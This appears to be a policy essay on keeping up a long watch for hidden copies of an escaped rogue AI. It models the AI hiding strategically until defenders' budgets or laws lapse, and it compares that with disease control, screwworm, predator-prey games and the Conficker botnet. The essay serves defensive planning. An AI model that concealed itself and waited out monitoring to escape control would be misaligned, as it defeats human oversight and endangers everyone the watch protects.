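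### Why the promise is hard to keep

Each of these policies requires defenders to commit now to keep watching later, when stopping will look like the better choice. A permanent watch at full strength would come under the same pressure as the long lottery. If the AI believed the watch was permanent, about a year of silence would bring the chance that it had survived below 0.125 per cent. Below that point another month of watching is no longer worthwhile, so defenders would want to stop.

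An AI that foresaw this would have hidden for the year, and the correct probability of survival would be about 44 per cent. Defenders can safely stop early only if the AI was sure that they wouldn't. They therefore have less reason to keep their promise to keep watching if the AI fully believes it.

Public health programmes have often failed to keep watching after success. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) reviewed historical cases in which malaria came back. *Relegating malaria resurgences to history* (Newman, 2012) summarises the review as finding that, over some 80 years, the vast majority of resurgences were due at least partly to weakened control programmes, and that the most common factor was a lack of resources. Because the review looked for resurgences, it can't show how many programmes kept their funding and stayed free of malaria.

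Local funding for malaria control fell in China's Huai River Basin after the region achieved basic elimination in 1987, according to *Lessons from failure to success on malaria elimination*. The disease control centre in Yongcheng spent an average of 9,820 yuan a year on malaria from 1987 to 1991, and nothing from 1992 to 2002. Malaria returned from 2003, and the cuts were one of several reasons.

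A paper on tuberculosis filed with the Rhode Island Legislature (2026) describes the same sequence as a "U-shaped curve of concern". Cases fall, the need seems less compelling, officials cut funding, and cases rise again. Funding can also fall for unrelated reasons. In an article excerpted in KFF's *Additional Resources Needed To Stave Off TB Resurgence*, the tuberculosis specialist Lee Reichman blamed one round of cuts on the sequester, a set of automatic reductions across the US federal budget.

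The malaria and tuberculosis cases matter here because of what they suggest about people. An AI with access to the public record could draw the same lesson and, unlike a parasite or bacterium, deliberately wait for a budget cut. If it expected defenders to behave as health departments have, it would have good reason to stay hidden.

### Ways to bind a future government

A law could require the watch to continue until the legislature repealed it. Repeal is public and takes time, which gives defenders some protection against a hasty decision. But a legislature can keep the law and underfund the programme, sometimes just by leaving the budget unchanged. At the Guoyang centre, also in the Huai River Basin, the average malaria budget fell by only 11 per cent in yuan after 1991, but by 44 per cent after inflation. A law meant to last for decades would have to specify what the watch must be able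 to detect, rather than a fixed sum, which buys less each year.

An endowment would remove the annual vote by paying for the watch out of investment income. Its trustees could still lose money, a government in difficulty might seize the fund, and the income might not keep up with the number of machines that need checking. Even with secure funding, the watch could fail because trustees could go on paying for methods that no longer find anything.

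Automatic monitoring built into networks and data centres keeps running unless somebody decides to turn it off, but it can decay without anyone noticing. As computers change, detectors tuned to the original AI may stop recognising its copies, and a broken detector looks the same as one with nothing to detect. Defenders would need to test the detectors regularly with harmless samples, and the testers' jobs would be easy to cut to save money.

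A permanent defence can eventually fail, as the long campaign against the New World screwworm shows. The screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle and other animals. To keep it out of North America, aircraft drop factory-bred sterile males, and the wild females that mate with them lay eggs that don't hatch. Construction Physics' *The Fall and Rise of Screwworm* describes a barrier of sterile flies that COPEG, a joint US-Panamanian organisation, has maintained at the border of Panama and Colombia since the early 2000s. The barrier failed in about 2023, and by June 2026 the fly was back in Texas.

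Entomologists interviewed for *Democrats’ and Republicans’ Screwworm Blame Spin* (2026) suspected that the screwworm had returned because the strain of sterile flies had failed, after problems that built up over decades. American politicians instead blamed each other's budgets and border policies. The entomologists thought better monitoring might have slowed the fly's return but would not have prevented it. If they are right, the barrier broke even though the programme had never stopped.

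### Restarting a campaign

Defenders who can't promise a permanent watch could agree in advance on a trigger, such as one confirmed copy of the AI, that restarts the campaign without a new political debate. This would reduce what the AI gains by growing after the watch ends, much as a permanent low-level watch does.

The trigger for restarting the hunt has to be sensitive. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response the first time, and a second start might be just as contentious. The five-level warning scale from the Institute for Security and Technology could supply a threshold, but it would classify a returning AI inconsistently. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in deployed systems, so a single copy found after years of silence might belong there. Level 4 includes evidence of strategic concealment, so the same copy would move there if analysts decided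 that it had been hiding on purpose. A restart rule shouldn't depend on analysts settling whether the AI meant to hide.

Low counts can also be falsely reassuring. KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight* reports that the United States had 473 confirmed screwworm cases in 1971 and nearly 100,000 the next year. In 2026 the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, pointed to a total of 48 cases, only four of them in August, as a sign that the response was working. The entomologist Dave Taylor had warned that the numbers probably wouldn't stay low. Reuters' *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026) later put the total at 120.

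Even a prompt decision achieves little without spare capacity. Reuters reports that COPEG decided in April 2023 to raise production from 20 million sterile flies a week to 100 million. Its plant reached that figure 19 months later, the month Mexico confirmed its first cases, and officials already knew it wasn't enough. The campaign that cleared the United States in the 1960s had used 500 million a week.

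A similar delay would undo most of the benefit of a reduced watch on an AI. With λ2 at 0.1 and an immediate response, the AI's position after the cut is worth 0.31. If defenders needed 19 months to act on each discovery, it would be worth at least 0.67, because a population they had already found could keep growing while they rebuilt their teams. The AI would then hide for at least 65 months before the cut instead of 40. To make a credible promise to restart, defenders must therefore keep people, equipment and legal powers ready during years when they have nothing to do.

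### Waiting contests between predators and prey

When a crab hides in its burrow, the predator outside must decide how long to wait, and the crab must decide when to come out. Hugie (2003), in *The waiting game*, calculated what each should do when the refuge is safe but the prey can't see whether the predator is still there. The prey is in much the same position as a hidden AI facing a secret end date.

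Hugie looked for an evolutionarily stable pair of strategies, in which no predator or prey could do better by changing how long it waited. The predators' waits should resemble a negative exponential distribution, with many short waits and a few long ones. A memoryless end date produces the same pattern. The prey's waits should be more variable, with a long tail, and the predator should rarely outwait the prey.

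*A waiting game between the black-bellied plover and its fiddler crab prey* (Hugie, 2004) tested these predictions in the field. Both distributions had roughly the expected shape, they overlapped very little, and the plovers seldom outwaited the crabs. This is good support for the general pattern in one pair of species, but the shapes alone don't prove that either animal is responding to the other as the model assumes. Other crabs fit less well. In *Hiding behaviour in fiddler crabs* (2003), Jennions, Backwell and colleagues frightened a different species with artificial stimuli and found that 95 per cent came out within 2.3 minutes. A predator could learn to predict when these crabs will emerge, and Jennions and colleagues note that theory has yet to explain why the times vary so little.

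Prey can also adjust how long they hide to suit the threat. In *Risk assessment in the plateau pika (Ochotona curzoniae)*, pikas, small relatives of rabbits, hid for 898 seconds after a model falcon approached and for 248 seconds after a model wolf did. An AI might likewise use how hard defenders had searched to judge how long they would persist. A very aggressive search could then lead it to wait longer.

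Little egrets hunting goldfish leave and return instead of waiting beside the refuge, which is closer to restarting a campaign than to keeping a constant watch. *Playing the waiting game* (Katz, Abramsky and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which each egret had three pools, with 15 fish and some cover in each. The fish spent 65 per cent of their time in the open when no egret was present and 2 per cent when one was. After a visit, they stayed under cover for 20.3 minutes on average, and the egrets came back after 21.1. That was not significantly different from 18.6 minutes, the return time that would have caught the most fish. The egrets could learn when to return by visiting the same pools repeatedly, but defenders who had never seen a hidden AI come back would have no average hiding time to go by.

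In *A predator–prey foraging game* (Katz, Abramsky and colleagues, 2014), egrets stayed 35 per cent longer at pools with 25 fish than at pools with 15, although the fish in the sparser pools were more cautious. If budgets followed the number of sightings, defenders would likewise leave sooner as the survivors became harder to find.

*Coevolution of the Reckless Prey and the Patient Predator* (Berardo and Geritz, 2021) reaches the opposite conclusion about what a predator should do when prey are rare. In its model, a predator in a stand-off should stay if that will bring its next meal sooner than looking for other prey. Waiting therefore wastes time when prey are abundant, but the predator does better to stay with the one it has found when they are scarce. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the egrets were choosing how long to hunt at a pool full of fish, not how long to wait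 for a particular one.

Berardo and Geritz let both sides evolve in small steps and found three possible outcomes:

- Predators give up at once, and prey never do.
- Predators never give up, and prey can come out at any rate above a certain threshold.
- Predators die out, in some cases because both sides wait so long that the predators catch too little.

Predators that start out impatient, or that adapt more slowly than their prey, are more likely to end up with the first outcome. Prey that wait longer always do better, as long as predators sometimes give up. Once predators never give up, how long the prey wait makes no difference. The illustrative model gives a stronger result: hiding from a permanent watch is a mistake. The results differ because hidden copies of an AI lose something each month they wait, while the prey in Berardo and Geritz's model lose nothing by waiting.

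All these contests reverse the roles in one respect, because a hidden AI is the side that threatens the other. Beauchamp and Ruxton (2012), in *Changes in antipredator vigilance over time caused by a war of attrition*, simulated an animal that arrives at a feeding place where a predator may be lying in ambush. Over a broad range of conditions, the animal watched closely at first and relaxed later, while the predator attacked early. So vigilance can decline without making a long wait the attacker's best plan. This is encouraging, but the result probably holds only because a feeding animal may soon move on, whereas defenders and the systems they protect will still be there in ten years.

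The comparison with an AI fails in other ways too. A plover knows that the crab is in the burrow, whereas defenders may be watching for an AI that no longer exists. The plover's impatience is sensible because it can eat something else and loses only a meal by leaving, but the defenders' impatience might not be. A crab has to come out to feed, and stored copies of an AI have no such need. Selection has also adjusted animals' waiting times over countless encounters, while neither side in a first campaign against a rogue AI would have earlier ones to learn from. The biology supports the idea that searchers tend to leave first, but it can't be used to estimate how many months a rogue AI would wait.

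### An AI that loses nothing by waiting

Someone might object that every promise is useless against a patient AI. A copy on a disk doesn't get bored and could wait for a century, so it can outlast any government.

In the model, if defenders find hidden copies at a rate μ of 0.02 a month, the copies survive for 50 months on average, however patient they are. Ordinary turnover of equipment would alone remove copies at a rate of about 0.017 a month if owners replaced their machines every five years on average and didn't transfer the copy along with their other files. A copy that stays hidden also becomes obsolete, because after ten years it has to compete with systems, and get past defences, that are ten years newer.

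But waiting might also help the AI. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) argues that each generation of models brings self-replication closer to cheaper and more accessible hardware. A hidden copy can't improve itself by waiting, but the machines around it may become better suited to running it. If the AI expects g, the rate at which a growing population escapes, to double from 0.05 to 0.10 on a known date, it does better to hide for the last 18 months before that date, even if the watch never ends or weakens. To prevent this, defenders would have to raise λ from 0.5 to 0.95 when g doubles. A permanent watch therefore removes the reward for hiding only if it keeps pace with whatever makes escape easier.

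Most promises also don't have to last forever, only much longer than the opponent can wait. *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (2019) considers a defender with perhaps 40 patrols to send out over a 12-hour day, against an attacker who can hide nearby for about an hour. The attacker may gain something by counting the patrols as they pass, but the gain is small because the attacker can hide for only a small part of the day. At the baseline rates, a rogue AI facing a fixed watch of several decades is in a similar position to this attacker.

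The objection is correct when μ and r are both close to zero. If each is 0.001 a month, ten years of hiding reduces the AI's prospects by only about a fifth, compared with 97 per cent at the baseline rates. At those rates of 0.001, growing at once would still be slightly better than hiding if the watch never ended, but almost any doubt that it would last forever would make hiding better. If the AI could tell when the watch ended and thought it equally likely to end in any month, it would hide unless it expected the watch to last more than 400 years on average, compared with 22 years at the baseline rates.

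No institution could credibly promise to keep watch for 400 years. The AI would do no harm while it hid and waited, and the watch would become a form of indefinite containment, which Gruetzemacher expects people to be tempted to abandon. Defenders would gain more from better ways to detect hidden copies. Raising μ from 0.001 to 0.02 would shorten the watch from 400 years to about 37.

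## What would a permanent watch cost?

Somebody has to pay for a watch every month, whether or not any copies are left to find. To compare watches of different lengths, economists use present value, which is the sum that would cover all the future payments if defenders invested it today. Suppose that a full watch costs 1 unit a month, that a half watch costs 0.5 and finds growing copies half as often, and that defenders discount future payments at 0.25 per cent a month, or about 3 per cent a year. A full watch lasting T months then has a present value of

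[1 − exp(−0.0025T)]/0.0025

and a full watch that never ends costs 1/0.0025, or 400 units. Like the model's rates, these prices are invented.

The table lists the costs of four watches from the illustrative model, along with the chance that a surviving AI escapes if it knows the defenders' plan and responds as well as it can. The last column shows what happens if defenders are wrong about μ and never find any hidden copies.

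| Watch | Present value | Chance of escape if μ is 0.02 | Chance of escape if μ is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fades to nothing over 72.6 months | 26 | 9.4% | 40% |
| Full for 72.6 months, then ends | 66 | 9.4% | 40% |
| Full for 17.9 months, then half forever | 209 | 9.4% | 13% |
| Full forever | 400 | 8.9% | 8.9% |

If μ is 0.02, the permanent half watch costs 142 units more than the watch that ends after 72.6 months, and the AI is just as likely to escape. A short full watch leaves more survivors than a long one, but they then have to grow under a half watch instead of unopposed, and at these rates the two effects cancel.

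An AI that nobody is watching has an 83 per cent chance of escape. The half watch is therefore worth its extra cost of 142 monthly budgets only if the probability that the AI has survived, multiplied by the loss from its escape, exceeds 142/0.833, or about 170 monthly budgets. This figure is a lower limit because it assumes that every surviving population would outlast the fixed watch and that the half watch would then stop them all.

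The permanent half watch is worth more if hidden copies are harder to find than defenders think. With μ at zero, it cuts the chance of escape from 40 to 13 per cent, and the extra cost is worthwhile once the probability of survival times the loss exceeds about 530 monthly budgets. With μ at 0.01, the threshold is about 1,730. Both thresholds ignore the timing of the loss. If a full watch cost $1 billion a month, μ were zero and the AI had a 1 per cent chance of having survived, the loss from escape would have to exceed about $53 trillion to justify the extra cost. People who think an escaped AI could end civilisation would readily put the loss above that, unlike people who expect an expensive outbreak of computer crime.

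Defenders who have already reached the end of a 72.6-month watch could continue at half strength forever for another 200 monthly budgets. If copies had hidden throughout because they believed the end date, continuing would cut their chance of escape from 83 to 16 per cent. The extension is worth its cost if the probability that copies have survived, multiplied by the loss from an escape, exceeds about 300 monthly budgets. The reduction depends on surprising the AI, which would have planned for an extension it expected.

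The cost of a permanent watch also depends heavily on the discount rate. The permanent half watch would cost 439 units more than the fixed watch at a rate of 0.1 per cent a month, but only 48 units more at 0.5 per cent. The fading watch costs the least at any of these rates, as long as the shrinking team can keep μ at 0.02.

### Twenty million dollars a year for a fly

The barrier of sterile flies in Panama is a permanent defence with a known budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026), the US Department of Agriculture has spent about $20 million a year of its regular funds on the barrier since the 2012 financial year. This pays for 20 million sterile flies a week and for fieldwork in the barrier zone. The department pays 90 per cent of the costs of COPEG, the joint organisation that runs the barrier, and Panama pays the rest.

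The return appears to have been very good. The Congressional Research Service's earlier briefing, also titled *New World Screwworm*, gives the department's 2025 estimate that its investment saved the American cattle industry $2.3 billion a year. An agency has reason to overestimate the value of its own programme, but even a tenth of that estimate would be more than ten times the annual cost.

The work of maintaining the barrier grew while the budget stayed flat. The number of cattle in Darién, the province where the barrier lies, rose from about 64,000 in 2006 to 133,000 in 2022. In 2022, inspectors confirmed 621 screwworm cases in the barrier zone, the most since Panama declared the fly eradicated in 2006. COPEG hired temporary inspectors and raised production to 24 million sterile flies a week, and cases fell by 30 per cent from August to September. In January 2023, the fly began to spread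 beyond the barrier.

According to the Congressional Research Service, neither governments nor international organisations have announced why the barrier failed. The department lists several contributing factors, including the growth in cattle, farmers who did not know how to care for wounds, and shortages of good materials for raising flies. Entomologists also suspect that the strain of sterile flies had weakened. More money might have helped with the strain and with most of the listed factors, but only if somebody had diagnosed the problem in time.

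The failure has cost far more than the watch did. Between the 2024 financial year and May 2026, the department committed $999 million of emergency funds to the response. At the discount rate used above, maintaining the old barrier forever at $20 million a year has a present value of about $670 million, which less than three years of emergency commitments have already exceeded. The comparison is slightly unfair, because $726 million of the emergency money is for a fly factory in Texas that could be useful for decades.

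The extra capacity will arrive late. Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest as shortage of sterile flies complicates* (2026) reports that the Texas factory should open in April 2027 and that production will then take time to build up. Factories in Panama and Mexico together make about 200 million flies a week, too few for the area now affected. When the department shifted its releases towards Arizona and New Mexico, more cases appeared in South Texas.

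The lull in August 2026, which the agriculture secretary had taken as a sign that the response was working, did not last. Officials reported only three new infestations in September, but then 36 in October and 104 in November, bringing the total to 191 by November 29 (KEDT, *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge*, 2026). The entomologist Sonja Swiger told Marfa Public Radio that the summer had been too hot and dry for the fly. The wording of official counts can make such a lull look better than it is. A case is "inactive" when the individual animal needs no further measures, but the land around it may still have flies (Gibbs, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, 2026).

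Small outbreaks have been much cheaper. When the fly appeared in deer in the Florida Keys in 2016, the federal government spent about $3.2 million and declared it eradicated again by March 2017. The Panama factory was already running then, and its flies weren't needed to stop a continental outbreak. A permanent watch may therefore be valuable partly because it keeps resources ready for other emergencies.

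Flies spreading north from South America have to pass through a narrow strip of land, so the fly barrier could protect a continent with one factory and a few aircraft. A watch for a rogue AI would have no equivalent strip to patrol, because copies of the AI can be on any suitable machine.

Polio surveillance has a similar disadvantage, because silent infections can persist wherever people live, and each positive sewage sample costs more to find as the virus disappears. A health ministry that judged the tests by how often they found the virus would cancel them when a negative result was most informative. An AI watch would be cancelled at the same stage if its managers reported the cost per copy found.

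### Six years of watching Conficker

Conficker was a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. It generated new web addresses each day, and its author could use them to send instructions to the infected computers. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, describes how companies, researchers and internet registries tried to register or block every address before the author could use it.

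At first the defenders had to deal with 250 addresses a day. In early 2009 the author released a version that would generate 50,000 a day under 116 domains, most of them belonging to individual countries. They had less than three weeks to organise a response across more than 100 countries, and the defenders largely succeeded.

Much of the cost never appeared in a budget. Many members had other full-time jobs and worked on the campaign at night and on weekends. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, waived its fees, and most registrars charged nothing. Relying on donated time and services made the campaign possible but also made mistakes hard to prevent. Two slips in March 2009 left addresses unregistered, and more computers upgraded to the new version. Some members thought a paid staff of two or three people might have avoided such errors.

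In an earlier campaign, after authorities took down the servers controlling the Srizbi botnet, the security firm FireEye began registering the addresses that infected computers would contact next. After about two weeks it could no longer afford to continue, and the criminals regained control. They didn't have to hide in the meantime, because the infected computers kept looking for instructions by themselves.

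Conficker's author released the last version on 8 April 2009 and had sent no further updates or instructions by the time the Rendon Group wrote its report in mid-2010. At least five million computers were still infected, so the author could have regained a very large botnet if the defenders had stopped blocking Conficker. Since February 2009, the defenders had been asking how the effort would end, without agreeing on an answer. The registries wanted to know how long they would have to commit resources, and some eventually refused to keep blocking the later version. Defenders spoke of burnout, and several said they would prepare for a longer campaign if they could start again.

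In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) studied Conficker six years after defenders had taken over its addresses. The attackers had abandoned it by then, but nearly a million machines were still infected. The defenders of 2010 could not have known whether the attackers were gone for good, and they paid to guard against a return. The attackers never came back, and the defenders' work may be the reason.

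If the counts for 2010 and 2015 are comparable, infections fell by between 2 and 3 per cent a month. That is close to the rate of 0.02 that the illustrative model assumes for hidden copies, but it is not reassuring, because computers with Conficker were not hidden. They kept trying to contact addresses that the defenders controlled, so the defenders could locate them. The difficulty was getting somebody to clean them. The Register (2015) reports that the researchers were disappointed to find no evidence that leading national clean-up programmes had made a difference. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers may have thought a neutralised botnet too small a threat to justify the work.

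μ counts only copies that defenders remove. A watch could find the machines that hold hidden copies, but μ could still be very low if the owners had no reason to act. In that case, paying owners to clean or replace their machines might be a better use of money than another detector.

### What defenders would have to inspect

Nobody has run a watch for a rogue AI population, so there is no budget to compare with these. Nobody has measured how often defenders would find hidden copies of an AI or how much they would have to spend to double that rate, and these are the most important figures for the calculation. Any total in dollars would be a guess, but some parts of the watch would clearly be cheaper than others.

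Large data centres are probably the cheapest place to look, since there are relatively few of them and inspectors can check a sample of the chips. If an AI is using 1,000 of a data centre's 100,000 chips, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one that the AI is using. If it is using only eight, they would have to examine about 31,000 chips for the same chance. Sampling is therefore much better at finding a large training run or a big active population than a single copy, and it cannot find a copy in storage, which uses no chips.

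Cloud companies could check the identity of everyone who rents their computers. The cost would depend on the number of customers, not the number of machines, and the companies already collect payment details. The checks could slow the growth of a population that needs to rent computing, so they would mostly raise λ or lower g. They would identify who opened an account but not what is running on it. They would not affect stored copies that rent nothing or that were in place before the checks began.

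That leaves the computers in offices, homes and small businesses, where the swarm Gruetzemacher describes might survive longest. Searching them might raise μ more than anything else, but there are very many of them, and they belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

### A hundred alarms a month

Suppose defenders scan 10 million devices every month and the scan wrongly flags one clean device in 100,000. Even that very low error rate would produce 100 false alarms a month. If an analyst needs 20 hours to investigate each one, the alarms will occupy about 12 people full time. Scanning a billion devices would produce 10,000 false alarms a month, enough to occupy about 1,250 people.

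A permanent watch would weaken the alarms as evidence, which would matter more than the expense of staff. If five hidden copies remain among the 10 million devices and the scan finds each at a rate of 0.02 a month, it will find one about every ten months. Only about one alarm in a thousand will be real. Analysts who have investigated several hundred harmless files will struggle to treat the next one as a possible catastrophe. Even without years of false alarms behind them, OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the agents' activity three times before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue.

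Some false alarms will be hard to rule out. If there are 100 a month and analysts can clear 99 of them, defenders are left with an average of one possible sighting a month. The chance of twelve months without one is then about six in a million, so a rule of stopping after twelve quiet months would keep the watch going almost forever, even if the AI was extinct. Officials would soon be tempted to ignore unresolved alarms, though a well-hidden copy might produce the same kind. They should decide how to count these alarms before the watch begins.

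A more sensitive detector may be worth having even if it produces more false alarms. Suppose a new scan raises μ from 0.02 to 0.10 but also produces five times as many false alarms. Defenders would need about 63 analysts instead of 12 for their 10 million devices. But the longest an AI would hide before a known end date would fall from 72.6 months to 18.3. That could shorten the watch by more than four years, so paying analysts to investigate false alarms might be one of the better uses of the watch's budget.

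False alarms also harm people outside the watch. Defenders blocking Conficker's addresses sometimes took down legitimate websites by mistake, although the Rendon Group found few complaints and says the sites came back promptly. The worm was also due to send millions of computers to an address belonging to Southwest Airlines on 13 March 2009, which might have overwhelmed the company's website, but the airline redirected the address in time. If a false alarm about a rogue AI led defenders to disconnect a hospital's computer, patients could be harmed before it was reconnected.

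### Watching is cheaper than shutting things down

The cost of a permanent watch does not include shutting down networks or power. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme responses to an AI that has spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools sent after the rogue one. These are measures that a government could in principle take quickly and alone against an imminent and catastrophic threat. Their costs should not be added to the cost of looking for an AI that may no longer be running.

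Defenders should apply the stopping calculation to each measure separately. Under the standard rule, a watch that costs 1 unit a month ends after 13.4 silent months. If a network shutdown averts the same loss as that watch but costs 100 units a month, defenders should lift it after 3.9 silent months and continue the watch until 13.4.

If any surviving copies are hidden, silence hardly changes the probability that they exist, and the same calculation would keep the network down for about 97 months. Any government would restore the network sooner than that because people could no longer bear the shutdown, and it should give that as its reason. If it announced that the AI was gone, voters would reasonably ask why they were still paying for a watch.

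### Surveillance powers without an end date

A watch on ordinary devices needs software that can read what is stored on them. Whoever controls the software could also search for other things, such as political documents or the names of a journalist's sources. Governments often ask for unusual powers in an emergency, and people may accept them because they expect the emergency to end. In a hunt for a hidden AI, nobody can confirm that the emergency has ended, so officials who wanted to keep the powers could always argue that the AI might still be hiding.

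Conficker raised smaller versions of these problems. The Rendon Group acknowledges that some people might question the defenders' authority to take down addresses without a regulator's oversight. It also reports that, according to some analysts, China took over addresses that already had owners without investigating them first. The traffic from infected computers was sensitive because attackers could have used it as a list of vulnerable machines. The defenders stored it at a university, as a neutral party, and agreed on rules about who could use it.

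An AI watch could copy those arrangements and add stricter ones. The scanner could be limited to reporting whether it had found a match for the AI. An independent body could be required to approve every change to what the scanner looks for, and courts could bar any other use of the results. These limits would make abuse harder, but they would have to last as long as the watch, and the overseers would be as prone to fatigue as the analysts.

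The usual protection against emergency powers is a law that expires unless the legislature renews it. Here, an expiry date conflicts with the purpose of the watch because the AI can wait for it. Suppose a full watch comes up for renewal every five years and each vote has a 10 per cent chance of ending it immediately. In the illustrative model, the AI would then do better to hide for the 18 months before each vote. This incentive to hide would disappear only if the chance of ending the watch were below about 0.7 per cent, and a vote so likely to renew the watch would not be a check on the government.

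The law might let citizens end the watch without rewarding the AI for hiding, if a vote against renewal began a gradual reduction instead of ending the watch immediately. If the watch then faded over 72.6 months, at the pace worked out earlier, the AI would gain nothing by hiding before the vote, however likely the legislature was to vote against renewal. But citizens would have to put up with a shrinking amount of surveillance for six more years. Scanning private devices, the most intrusive part, could not simply be stopped first, because it may be what keeps μ above zero.

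### Paying for everyone else's safety

If a watch prevents an escape, every country benefits, including those that paid nothing. Suppose ten countries would each suffer a tenth of the loss. If all ten shared the cost, the permanent half watch would be worthwhile to them if the probability of survival times the total loss exceeded 530 monthly budgets. For one country paying for the whole watch and counting only its own losses, the threshold would be 5,300. (Both figures assume that μ is zero.) Each country would prefer to let another pay, so the watch might not happen even though all ten would be better off with it.

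Conficker's defenders faced this problem as the months went by. Some registries felt that they were spending a lot of staff time for everyone's benefit, even without fees. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* says that attackers had low costs and a high reward, while defenders had high costs and a modest reward. It also warns that the defenders' communication channels were difficult to sustain.

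The fly barrier avoided the problem for a long time because one country had enough to gain. If the department's estimate is even roughly right, the United States could pay nearly the whole bill, let Central America and Mexico benefit, and still gain far more than it spent. A rich country that feared a rogue AI enough might do the same, and might also pay for searches in countries that could not afford them.

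Paying for a search abroad does not guarantee permission to carry it out. In April 2025 the US agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, complained to her Mexican counterpart, Julio Berdegué, that Mexico was restricting the aircraft that dropped sterile flies and charging import duties on the flies and equipment, although the United States was paying for everything. Berdegué replied that Mexican law required the American airline to work with a Mexican partner, and that the airline had submitted its papers only in March. They had this dispute even though both governments wanted to stop the fly. A foreign government asking to search private computers for an AI that nobody had seen in years should expect much more resistance.
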